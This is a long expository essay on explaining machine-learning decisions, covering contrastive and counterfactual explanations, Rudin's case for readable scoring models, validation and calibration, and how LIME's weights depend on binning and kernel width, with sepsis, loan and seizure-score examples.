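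Under Lipton's condition, a feature with a smaller weight can be a better explanation than one with a larger weight. Suppose the doctor wonders why the model gave her patient a 78 percent risk of sepsis but gave the man in the next bed 20 percent. Lactate has the largest weight for her patient, but the man's lactate is just as high, so the answer has to be something he lacks, such as low blood pressure, even if that comes fourth on the list.

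Miller's own example is a program that identifies arthropods in photographs, using features like these:

| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

A user asks why a program labelled a photograph as a spider rather than a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. Flies and beetles both have six legs, so if the user asked why another animal was a fly rather than a beetle, the program would answer that it has five eyes instead of two. The program does not need to list every feature of a spider or a fly to answer these questions, which is why Lipton and Miller think contrastive questions are easier to answer than plain ones.

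Specifying a foil shortens an explanation less than the example suggests. Spiders and beetles differ in four of the five features, but the explanation from Miller's program includes only the legs. Lipton lists this among the problems his account leaves open, because real cases nearly always involve several differences, and some may have opposite effects. With a few dozen laboratory values, the foil will shorten the doctor's list, but not to one item.

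A study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, which Miller reports, supports the idea that people think in contrasts. Some participants described robots, and others explained why the robots belonged to a certain category. The first group mentioned more features, while the second concentrated on those that set one category apart from another. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2017) sets out the continuing dispute over whether every explanation is contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also discusses, think that people sometimes just want to know how something came about, usually out of curiosity, and ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. An operator who doubts a score has usually been surprised by it, so contrastive explanation is relevant to her even if some explanations are not contrastive.

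A more practical difficulty is that people often leave the foil unstated. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it shut. It doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either. A doctor who asks "Why 78 percent?" may want to know why the score isn't the 20 percent she expected, why it has risen from yesterday's 35 percent, or why it differs from the score of the man in the next bed, and each of these questions has a different answer.

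Software cannot solve this problem by comparing the output with every alternative at once, since Lipton showed that this amounts to asking for all the causes. Miller suggests asking the user for the foil, inferring it from gestures or eye movements, or assuming that the user has the normal case in mind. For example, a program that diagnoses glaucoma could compare the patient with a typical person who does not have it. If the assumption is wrong, the user gets a true answer to a question they did not ask, and the screen may not reveal the mismatch.

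### How people select causes

Cheng and Novick (1991) observe that an investigator asked what caused an airplane crash is unlikely to say gravity. Gravity was necessary, but people regard it as an enabling condition and reserve the word "cause" for something like a failed component. Hilton and Slugoski propose that people choose the abnormal condition as the cause. The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger depended on both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but people name the seals because oxygen is present at every launch and faulty seals are not. Other psychologists distinguish causes from conditions differently, and Cheng and Novick ran two experiments to test a rival model against Hilton and Slugoski's.

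Kahneman and Tversky showed that people readily focus on whatever was unusual when they imagine how an event could have gone differently. Their participants read about a Mr Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. In one version Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had taken his normal route but left early. Participants then completed a sentence beginning "If only", as a member of his family might. They tended to change the route if they had read about the unusual one, and the time if they had read about the early departure. When the researchers asked people to take the perspective of the teenager's family, they more often changed something the teenager had done.

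People also tend to undo events that were within a person's control. In a study by Girotto and colleagues, Mr Bianchi comes home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she later dies. His choice to stop at a bar had delayed him, as had three events outside his control, such as abnormal traffic. Participants overwhelmingly undid the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. They were less inclined to undo a stop that an asthma attack had forced on him.

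People also prefer causes that were necessary. Suppose a species of beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. The temperature explains a particular beetle's long wings better than its mutation does, because the other mutation would have had the same effect. Woodward adds that people like a cause that is sufficient by itself. A third mutation that lengthened the wings at any temperature would be a better explanation than temperature and a mutation together.

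A designer who followed these findings would show the doctor an abnormal laboratory value before the patient's age, even if age had more influence on the score. That order seems sensible because she can already see how old the patient is, but people use these preferences to explain events that nobody doubts happened, whereas the doctor doubts the score. Whether a factor can be changed is a particularly poor guide to what she needs to know. A refused applicant wants to hear about a debt he can repay, not about his age. The doctor cannot change which ward ordered the blood test, but she would have an excellent reason to distrust the model if it relied on the ward.

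Miller also reports an experiment that counts against very short explanations. Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations of song recommendations that varied in accuracy and in how many of the causes they covered. People understood the recommender best when the explanations were both accurate and complete, though these took more effort to follow. They liked accurate but incomplete explanations least, and a short list of true reasons is an explanation of this kind.

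### Causes and probabilities

Someone draws a red ball from a bag and asks why it is red. "Because all the balls in the bag are red" is true but does not explain how this ball came to be red, whereas "because someone painted it" does. Miller gives a similar example of a student who asks why she got 50 percent in an exam. Hearing that most students got about 50 percent will not satisfy her, because she wants to know what was wrong with her answers.

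By the same reasoning, a doctor who asks why the score is so high will be dissatisfied to hear that 78 of every 100 patients with similar readings turned out to have sepsis. She may still find that figure the most useful thing on the screen, because it bears directly on whether to treat, even though it doesn't explain the score. Miller distinguishes an explanation, which gives the causes of a decision, from a justification, which gives reasons to think the decision a good one. His findings are about explanations, and an operator with a few minutes to accept or override a score may have more use for a justification.

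The word "cause" also needs care. "The risk is high because lactate is high" states what caused the model's high score, but a hurried reader could easily take it as a causal claim about the patient. High lactate did not cause the patient's infection, and in a patient who has just had a seizure it may have nothing to do with infection.

### Explanation as conversation

Hilton divides explaining into two stages. The speaker first works out what caused the event and then conveys it to someone, trying to close a particular gap in that person's knowledge. The second stage is a conversation, so he argues that it should follow the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for conversations in general:

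- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the listener needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people adapt explanations in this way. Participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a fight at school. They then explained the assault to a researcher posing as a partner who knew about George's character, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. Participants chose causes they thought the partner did not know, and explained the same assault differently to different partners.

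Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) formalize this idea in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. In their example, Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan, and Bob asks why. The model assumes she will be tanned if she was in Rome and it was sunny there, or if she went to a tanning salon. Five combinations of Rome, sun and salon are consistent with the tan. Alice answers that she was in Rome. Being in Rome helped cause the tan in only two of the five combinations, both of them sunny, so Bob also learns about the weather. If he already knew that it had rained in Rome all week, her answer would puzzle him. Harding and colleagues conclude that one can judge an explanation only in relation to what the listener already knew.

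Telling people too much can also weaken the effect of the information that matters. Tetlock and Boettger asked participants to predict the grades of a student called David. Some learned only how many hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Others also learned irrelevant details about him, and their predictions were less extreme in both cases. The participants apparently assumed that anything they had been told must matter. In a later experiment, the effect disappeared when the researchers said they had chosen the details at random. A list of ten feature weights might dilute the one or two important entries in the same way, although these experiments did not involve feature weights.

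Software is at a disadvantage here because it rarely has information about what its user knows. The sepsis model has no record of the seizure. A colleague would hear about it as soon as the doctor said, "But he's just had a fit", and would change his explanation or his mind. Some early programs did track their users' knowledge. Cawsey's EDGE, for example, used people's answers to questions to estimate what they knew and adjusted its explanations accordingly, but Miller describes its evaluation as anecdotal. He also doubts that a program should explain every output unasked, because people learn how a system behaves, and explanations they no longer need distract them.

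In the imagined dialogue with the arthropod program, the follow-up questions help the user more than the first answer does. She asks how the program knows that the animal has eight legs, and it highlights the legs it counted in the photograph so she can count them herself. She then asks why it did not say octopus, since an octopus can have eight legs too, and it replies that it classifies only arthropods. She can now catch a miscount, and she knows that the program's answer is worthless for pictures of anything other than arthropods. Neither benefit depends much on contrast or selection. The first comes from being able to check a claim, which is closer to the view that explanations should help people verify an answer.

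### Surrogates as scientific models

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, use Miller's survey to argue that local surrogates differ in kind from everyday explanations, and compare them to scientific models. Newton's physics is wrong at very large and very small scales, but engineers use it because they know where it holds. Similarly, a linear surrogate can describe a black box well near one case and badly elsewhere. They write that most methods in the field are at best "locally reliable but globally misleading".

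In one of their examples, a person is told that an insect has six legs and four wings, and takes it for a bee. If it has three wings, she will probably still think it is a bee, but one that has lost a wing. If it has two, she may decide it is a fly. The effect of a missing wing therefore depends on how many are missing, but a linear model gives each missing wing the same effect. Legs and wings also interact, as fever and cough did in the flu model.

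A surrogate can still be useful to someone who knows its limits. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe it as a do-it-yourself kit that a trained person can use to ask what would happen if the data were different and to build her own contrastive explanations. An engineer auditing the sepsis model can do this, and can test how far from the original case the surrogate remains accurate. The doctor sees one list and cannot tell whether it would still hold if the patient's lactate were a little lower. For people in the doctor's position, and for those affected by a decision, Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend explanations that give a contrast directly.

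### Counterfactual explanations

The best-known technical method for doing this comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused him a loan because his income was £30,000, and that he would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. They designed these explanations to help the person affected understand the decision, contest it or get a different result next time.

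The method searches for an altered case x′ that is close to the original case x but gives the desired output y′. It solves

argmin over x′ of max over λ of [ λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

The first term is large when the model's output f(x′) is far from the target. The second is the distance between the altered case and the original. In practice, the search starts with a modest λ, finds the best x′, and then raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. The method returns one specific case and the model's actual output for it. Unlike LIME, it does not approximate the model, so there is no surrogate whose fit needs checking.

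Everything then depends on what counts as close. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the features and MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies. To find it, one takes the median of the feature, works out how far each person is from that median, and takes the median of those distances. Dividing by it makes a change cheap in a feature that varies a lot. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squaring them, favours solutions that change a few features and leave the others alone, which makes the result easier to read.

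They show how much the choice of distance measure matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the answer for one strong student was an impossible earlier grade average of −1.6 instead of 3.7. When they rescaled the features to allow for their different spreads, the answer became a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1 instead of 48.

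The same test shows that a counterfactual can leave out a feature the model used. The data led the network to favour white students, and the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, although the network used race for them too. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual shows that the decision depended on the features it changes, but not that the other features were irrelevant.

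The nearest counterfactual may also be unrealistic. With images, the search for one is nearly the same as the search attackers use to fool classifiers. It can find pixel changes that nobody could see but that give the picture a completely different label. An explanation that the label would have been different if those pixels had been slightly darker would be true, but no operator could use it.

### Choosing a counterfactual for a loan

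A simple lending model shows how many choices remain. Suppose the model takes an applicant's income in tens of thousands, doubles it, subtracts 3 for each missed payment, and approves the loan if the result is at least 4. The applicant earns 30,000 and has missed one payment.

| Case | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3 | refuse |
| Income of 35,000 | 2 × 3.5 − 3 × 1 = 4 | approve |
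| No missed payment | 2 × 3 − 3 × 0 = 6 | approve |
| Income of 35,000, second missed payment | 2 × 3.5 − 3 × 2 = 1 | refuse |

Either a higher income or a clean record would have been enough, so there are two true counterfactual explanations. Suppose the typical deviation is one for missed payments and 10,000 for income. Then the raise has a distance of 0.5 and the clean record a distance of 1, and the method reports the raise. At a lender whose customers have more similar incomes, the typical deviation might be 4,000. The raise then has a distance of 1.25, and the method reports the missed payment. The two lenders could use exactly the same model and explain the same refusal differently, because of how much their other customers earn. (If more than half of the customers have never missed a payment, the typical deviation is zero and the formula breaks down, so the lender has to choose some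 other scale.)

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) raise this arbitrariness as one of their main objections in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Statistical spread doesn't measure how much money, time or effort a change would require of a particular person. The paper compares counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that American lenders have long had to give when they refuse credit. Official guidance suggests finding these reasons by comparing the applicant with the average successful applicant. If that person earns 40,000 and has missed no payments, our applicant is two points short on income and three points short on payments, so the missed payment comes first. At the lender with widely varying incomes, the counterfactual method would have named income.

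The choice also matters to the loan officer. Suppose the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake. "With an income of 35,000 we would have approved the loan" is correct, but it gives him no reason to check the payment record. "Without the missed payment we would have approved it" leads him to the error. If the missed payment was real, the applicant can't undo it and would rather hear about income. A method that measures only distance doesn't take into account which of them will read the explanation.

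One remedy is to show several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. That works well when the model has two features. With 40, many combinations of small changes may each be enough to change the decision, and someone still has to select among them. Barocas and colleagues add that if a lender shows enough counterfactuals, people can eventually reconstruct its model. A hospital advising its own doctors has less reason to worry about that.

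*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes counterfactuals that give sufficient reasons from those that give necessary ones. In the example, the raise is sufficient to change the outcome but not necessary, because a clean record would also change it. According to the paper, nearly all existing methods for explaining single cases belong to one family, which gives sufficient reasons. An officer who reads that an income of 35,000 would have been enough might wrongly conclude that income was the only problem.

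Another danger is that counterfactuals hold everything else constant, while an applicant's other circumstances may change. In the last row of the table, the applicant hears that he needs 35,000 and gets a raise, but he misses another payment in the meantime and the lender refuses him again. Barocas and colleagues give the example of someone who changes jobs to increase her income and so resets her length of employment, not knowing that the lender considered it.

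### Explanations that people prefer

Whoever selects and adapts an explanation gains influence. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could choose the counterfactual that leads an applicant towards the most profitable interest rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues worry that a dishonest explainer could attribute a decision to an acceptable feature, such as a postcode, that stands in for a legally protected one. Such an explanation could mislead even if every statement in it were accurate.

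Honest designers also face a difficulty, because people's preferences among explanations do not track the truth very closely. Read and Marcus-Newhall described a woman who was tired, nauseous and gaining weight. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one in which she had stopped exercising and had two separate illnesses. The simpler explanation may well be more likely in this case, so Lombrozo ran a similar task in which people were told how common the diseases were. Many still chose a single disease when a combination was more probable. Their preference for a single disease weakened when they knew the frequencies, and weakened further when they were given the probability of the combination.

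Miller suggests that designers could use such preferences. If the aim is to win a user's trust, he writes, simple explanations may serve better than likely ones, and a less likely but more convincing explanation may even be better "if we want them to act in some positive way". He acknowledges that the explainer and the listener then have different goals. This difference is serious for an operator, because a designer who wants the doctor to accept the sepsis score could give her one striking cause and leave out five weak ones, which would persuade her just as well when the score was wrong. In later work, Miller moves away from persuading people to accept a recommendation and towards helping them weigh the evidence themselves.

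## The case for readable models and for tested performance

Feature weights and counterfactuals add an explanation to a black-box model's score but leave the model unchanged. Two groups of critics doubt that this explanation helps the emergency doctor much. One group would replace the black box with a model she can read. The other would use whichever model predicts best, test it as thoroughly as a new drug, and show her the test results.

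### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any explanation of a black box "must be wrong" for some inputs. If a readable explanation matched the black box on every input, it would be just as good a model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases misdescribes one case in ten, and a doctor using it can't tell whether her patient's case is one of those.

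An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs using features the model never used. American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend only on factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. She would call such fitted models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

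The logical argument that an explanation must be wrong somewhere is strongest against a surrogate that stands in for a whole model. A counterfactual, by contrast, reports the model's actual output for an altered case, so it need not be wrong. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximations can improve people's working understanding of a black-box model and make clinicians more accurate when they use it. Whether approximations have these effects has to be tested, because logic can't settle it.

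Rudin's more practical objections concern the operator's job. COMPAS does not count the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and she suspects many don't know it is left out. COMPAS also needs more than 130 items of information. If clerks mistype 1 percent of them, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent.

### A model that fits on a card

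Doctors already use hundreds of readable models in the form of scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points. One of them, 2HELPS2B, estimates the risk that a hospital patient will have a seizure. It uses the patient's history and an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. A machine-learning method chose the points from 5,427 recordings, and *BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring* gives the whole model:

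| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges that may be part of a seizure | 2 |
| Periodic discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side | 1 |
| Any periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
| Isolated epilepsy-like discharges | 1 |
| History of seizures | 1 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
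|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

The risks follow the formula 1 / (1 + e^(3 − total)), so each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. A patient with periodic discharges on one side, isolated discharges and a recorded history of seizures has a total of 3 and a risk of 50 percent. If his wife tells the doctor that the earlier "seizure" was a faint, the doctor takes off one point and the risk falls to 27 percent. With a black box, the doctor could do this only if she were able to change the record and rerun the model. The card is less help with facts it leaves out. The doctor can see that it doesn't count a new drug the patient is taking, but she has to guess how many points to give it.

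Finding good points is hard work. Rudin describes a doctor who spent months adding, removing and rounding by hand. Her group's algorithm, RiskSLIM, searches for the whole numbers bⱼ between −10 and 10 that minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ · (number of non-zero bⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is item j for patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if the patient had the outcome and −1 if not. The first term is large when the points fit the data badly. The second adds λ for every item on the card, so an item stays only if it reduces the first term by more than λ.

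Additive models are the next step up in flexibility. They replace each item's fixed points with a curve:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The function g converts the expected outcome to a convenient scale, such as log-odds. A doctor could look up a lactate level on its curve and read off how much it adds, whatever the patient's other results are. But an additive model could not reproduce the earlier flu example, in which fever and cough reinforce each other, without a separate term for the pair. Dozens of features make hundreds of possible pairs, and each one a developer adds makes the model less readable, as Ulrike von Luxburg pointed out in a talk that Jessica Hullman described. *No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that such models need explaining too.

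### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin argues that readable models do not necessarily predict less well, at least for tables of meaningful features such as age, income or blood pressure. Many researchers assume they must, which she calls a myth. She reproduces a graph from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises, and notes that the graph is not based on data and has no units on its axes.

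Her evidence comes from several fields. On data from Broward County in Florida, three if-then rules predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it, but an additive model did as well as the black boxes and won a prize. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting them.

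Experts designed COMPAS by hand and it is not a machine-learning model, so beating it doesn't show that three rules can match the best algorithm. However, Rudin also cites studies in which readable and standard methods predicted rearrest about equally well. The grid example is more persuasive than the COMPAS comparison because it reflects how people build models in practice, with several rounds of cleaning the data and refitting the model.

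Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields. When data are limited, many quite different models often perform almost equally well. She calls these the Rashomon set, and if the set is large, it probably contains a readable model. She presents this as a theory, and it implies that an accurate, readable model is less likely to exist where only a narrow family of models does well.

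Readable models seem harder to build for images and text. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so an image has no natural list of items to assign points to. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved image recognition and that readability is much harder to define for images. She cites networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and reports that they are nearly as accurate as the original black boxes. A user can see which parts the network matched, but nobody can follow how it computes the similarity. Language models have no equivalent of the seizure card. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* concludes more generally that readable methods cannot adequately model many real problems.

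Even for tabular data, Rudin's original claim needs qualifying. *XNNTab (2025)* compares models on seven datasets by macro F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The better of two traditional readable methods, logistic regression and decision trees, scored 0.015 below the best black box on one dataset and 0.19 below it on another. The paper's own network, designed to be readable, came within 0.02 of the best black box on six datasets and fell 0.064 short on the seventh. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning (2025)* cites a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which black boxes were more accurate, but by a limited margin.

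Black-box models have meanwhile improved. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees ranked highest on the benchmark *TabArena (2025)*. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), by September 2026 the top ten were all either automated systems that tune and combine many models or tabular foundation models, which are large networks that have learned from many artificial tables how to predict a missing column. Prior Labs' latest has 220 million parameters. But a ranking doesn't show how much accuracy a particular hospital would lose by choosing a readable model, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures (2026)* still describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

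So the accuracy lost by using a readable model seems to vary from almost nothing to a lot, and it is hard to predict. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of a dataset were little help in choosing one, so a hospital would have to try several on its own records. One of Rudin's policy proposals therefore looks sensible whoever is right about the general trade-off. She would require anyone who introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Her stronger proposal would ban the black box if a readable model does equally well.

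### Testing in place of explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have never demanded an explanation for every treatment that works. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Plausible theories have also led to harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false. London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, careful testing matters more than an account of why something works. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" if their lower accuracy means more missed diagnoses.

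In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) describe the failures of current explanation methods and conclude that these methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They warn against making explainability a condition for clinical use. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation, which means testing a model on new patients from the institution that supplied its training data and then on patients from elsewhere.

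On this view the doctor would receive something like the leaflet that comes with a drug, giving the model's accuracy in tests, the decisions it is meant for, and the groups of patients for whom it does badly. London wants developers to designate approved uses as regulators do for medicines, run trials that measure what happens to patients, and keep checking accuracy afterwards. Natarajan, Binns and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* that developers should specify where people can and cannot trust a model, and do the same for any explanation method. In a 2020 talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi said that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because of the population it was trained on. She still saw a use for explanations in auditing models.

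The comparison with drugs holds only if the trial tests how patients fare when doctors use the model. Aspirin acts on the patient directly, but a prediction helps only through what someone does with it, so a slightly less accurate model could produce better results if doctors used it better. Making a model readable does not guarantee this. Ghassemi cites an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when the model was readable than when it was a black box.

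### Calibrated confidence figures

A track record covers all patients together. To distinguish between them, the doctor needs a confidence figure for each case, and it has to be calibrated. A model's figures are calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability p, the predicted outcome occurs in a share p:

P(outcome | stated probability = p) = p

On the seizure score, a total of 1 stands for a risk of about 12 percent. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied the score to shorter recordings at a hospital in Taiwan. Seizures followed within a day of 26 of the 218 recordings with a total of 1, which is also about 12 percent. The match was worse at the extremes. No seizures followed recordings with a total of 0, for which the card gives a risk of 5 percent, and seizures followed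 all five recordings with a total of 4 or more, for which the card gives at least 73 percent. Five recordings are too few to prove much, and the original score predicted seizures during longer monitoring.

A calibrated confidence figure is not necessarily useful. If a sepsis model is right about 80 patients in 100 and reports 80 percent confidence for every patient, the doctor learns nothing beyond the model's overall accuracy. Suppose instead that it accurately reports 95 percent for 40 patients and 70 percent for the other 60. It is still right about 80 patients, 38 in the first group and 42 in the second, but 18 of its 20 errors are now in the second group, so the doctor can spend her limited time on those patients.

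She can't tell from the figure which 18 of the 60 recommendations are wrong. If she has no other information, she should still follow all 60. The figure changes her decision only if she can examine the patient again, order another test, or use knowledge of her own that is more than 70 percent reliable.

### What tests can miss

A model's calibration can fail when it is used in a new place. Suppose one in five patients had sepsis where the developers tested the model, but only one in ten does at the doctor's hospital. Suppose also that septic patients have the same kinds of readings in both places, and so do other patients. The odds of sepsis before looking at any readings fall from 1:4 to 1:9, so the model's odds are too high by a factor of 9/4. A score of 78 percent then corresponds to a true risk of about 61 percent, and a points card would overstate the risk for the same reason.

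Some shifts are much harder to correct. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays very well until researchers tried it at other sites. It had learned to recognise a particular X-ray machine, which an intensive care unit used mostly for high-risk patients. External testing exposed the fault, as advocates of testing would expect. Rudin cites what appears to be the same research and argues that a readable model, or even an explained one, would have exposed it sooner. A model that leads in ordinary tests may also lose that lead on data from a new setting. Prior Labs acknowledges that earlier tabular foundation models fell behind conventional ones when the test cases came from a new group, such as another hospital, or from a later period, though its newest model has narrowed the gap.

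A prediction can also pass a test but be wrong for its intended use. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than average. They did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate, readable model in which they could correct the weight for asthma. London thinks the network was right about deaths under existing care and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs care, which nobody had validated it to do. But the asthma predictions would have counted as successes when compared with recorded deaths, so finding the problem required someone to see the pattern and know enough medicine to question it.

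Similarly, even if exactly 78 percent of patients with the same readings have sepsis, that average may not apply to the doctor's patient with the unrecorded seizure, because few of the others will have had a seizure just before the blood test. Developers could measure accuracy separately for patients with recent seizures, but only if the records mentioned the seizures. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, compares post-hoc explanation, tested reliability and readable design, and considers readable design the most promising for medicine, partly because of how clinicians have to use models in making decisions. With a points card, the doctor could at least see how much of the 78 percent came from lactate and work out the score without it.

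## Whether a local surrogate describes the model truly

A points card shows the emergency doctor exactly how much a high lactate adds to the score, while LIME gives her an estimate. Rudin argues that an explanation must misdescribe the model somewhere, but we can't tell from this argument where or by how much. Researchers have since derived mathematically what LIME's weights measure and tested how much they depend on settings the doctor never sees.

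### What the weights measure

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so LIME's weights can be compared with the true coefficients. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived the weights that a slightly simplified version of tabular LIME gives to such a model. Each weight is proportional to the true coefficient, and inputs that the model ignores get a weight of about zero. The weights settle on fixed values as LIME draws more altered copies of the case.

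However, the constant of proportionality differs from one input to the next. For a model that computes ten times its first input minus ten times its second, LIME's weights were about 11.4 and −4.1, as if the first input counted almost three times as much. When the researchers reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second input's weight became zero. They concluded that users should not read too much into the size of the weights.

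*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) extends the analysis to the standard software, which divides each numerical input into ranges, four by default. For a linear model, the weight of an input is then

weight = coefficient × (average value in the patient's range − mean of the averages in the other ranges)

Suppose a model adds 5 points of risk for each unit of lactate, and the average lactate in the four ranges is 1, 2, 3 and 6.

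| Patient's range | Average in that range | Mean of the other three | LIME's weight for lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 3.67 | −13.3 |
| Second | 2 | 3.33 | −6.7 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Highest | 6 | 2 | 20 |

If the patient is in the third range, the doctor sees a weight of zero, although every unit of lactate adds 5 points. Zero is a fair answer if she wants to know whether this patient's lactate puts the score above or below that of other patients, but a wrong one if she wants to know whether the model uses lactate. SHAP behaves similarly, since its weight for a linear model is the coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average.

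Garreau and von Luxburg regard these zeros as a fault because changing only the number of ranges can produce them. In one test with ten inputs, LIME gave clear weights with four ranges. With five ranges, the case fell in the middle range on every input, and all ten weights dropped to nearly zero.

Using ranges also means that patients who fall in the same range on every input get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the model scores them differently. Patients just on either side of a boundary can get quite different explanations. If the boundary between the second and third ranges is 2.5, a rise in lactate from 2.4 to 2.6 changes its weight from −6.7 to 0.

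### How the kernel width changes the answer

In the standard software, the kernel width has no effect on the weights for a linear model, but it does for models in which inputs interact. The flu model, in which fever and cough reinforce each other, gives different weights depending on how quickly the kernel discounts copies with missing symptoms:

| Kernel weight, one symptom missing | Kernel weight, both missing | Fever | Cough |
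|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

The model and the patient are the same in every row. A narrower kernel moves fever's weight towards 0.6, its effect in patients who, like this one, also have a cough. None of the rows contains a mistake, but the doctor would see only one and not know which.

Changing the kernel can even reverse the sign of a feature's weight. Suppose a rash raises another model's output by 0.2 in patients with a fever and lowers it by 0.3 in patients without. For a patient with both symptoms, LIME gives the rash a weight of −0.05 if all copies count equally and +0.03 if a copy's kernel weight halves with each missing symptom. Garreau and von Luxburg found such a reversal in a model trained on wine data, and they call it worrying because a reversed weight may be large enough to place the feature among the top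 ones.

They recommend a wide kernel and consider the default satisfactory. But under their formula for the default width, an altered copy that falls outside the patient's range on every input still gets about 51 percent of the full weight, however many inputs there are, so little locality is left. The surrogate's weight for lactate is then close to the model's average output for artificial patients in this lactate range minus its average output for those outside it. That difference describes the model's behaviour across a whole artificial population more than its behaviour near this patient.

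Narrowing the kernel, the seemingly obvious remedy, can leave the doctor with no explanation. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained one prediction of a wine classifier with three kernel widths. Widening the kernel from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features, and narrowing it to 0.1 set every feature's weight to zero. A kernel that narrow puts nearly all the weight on the case itself, so the surrogate has almost nothing to compare it with.

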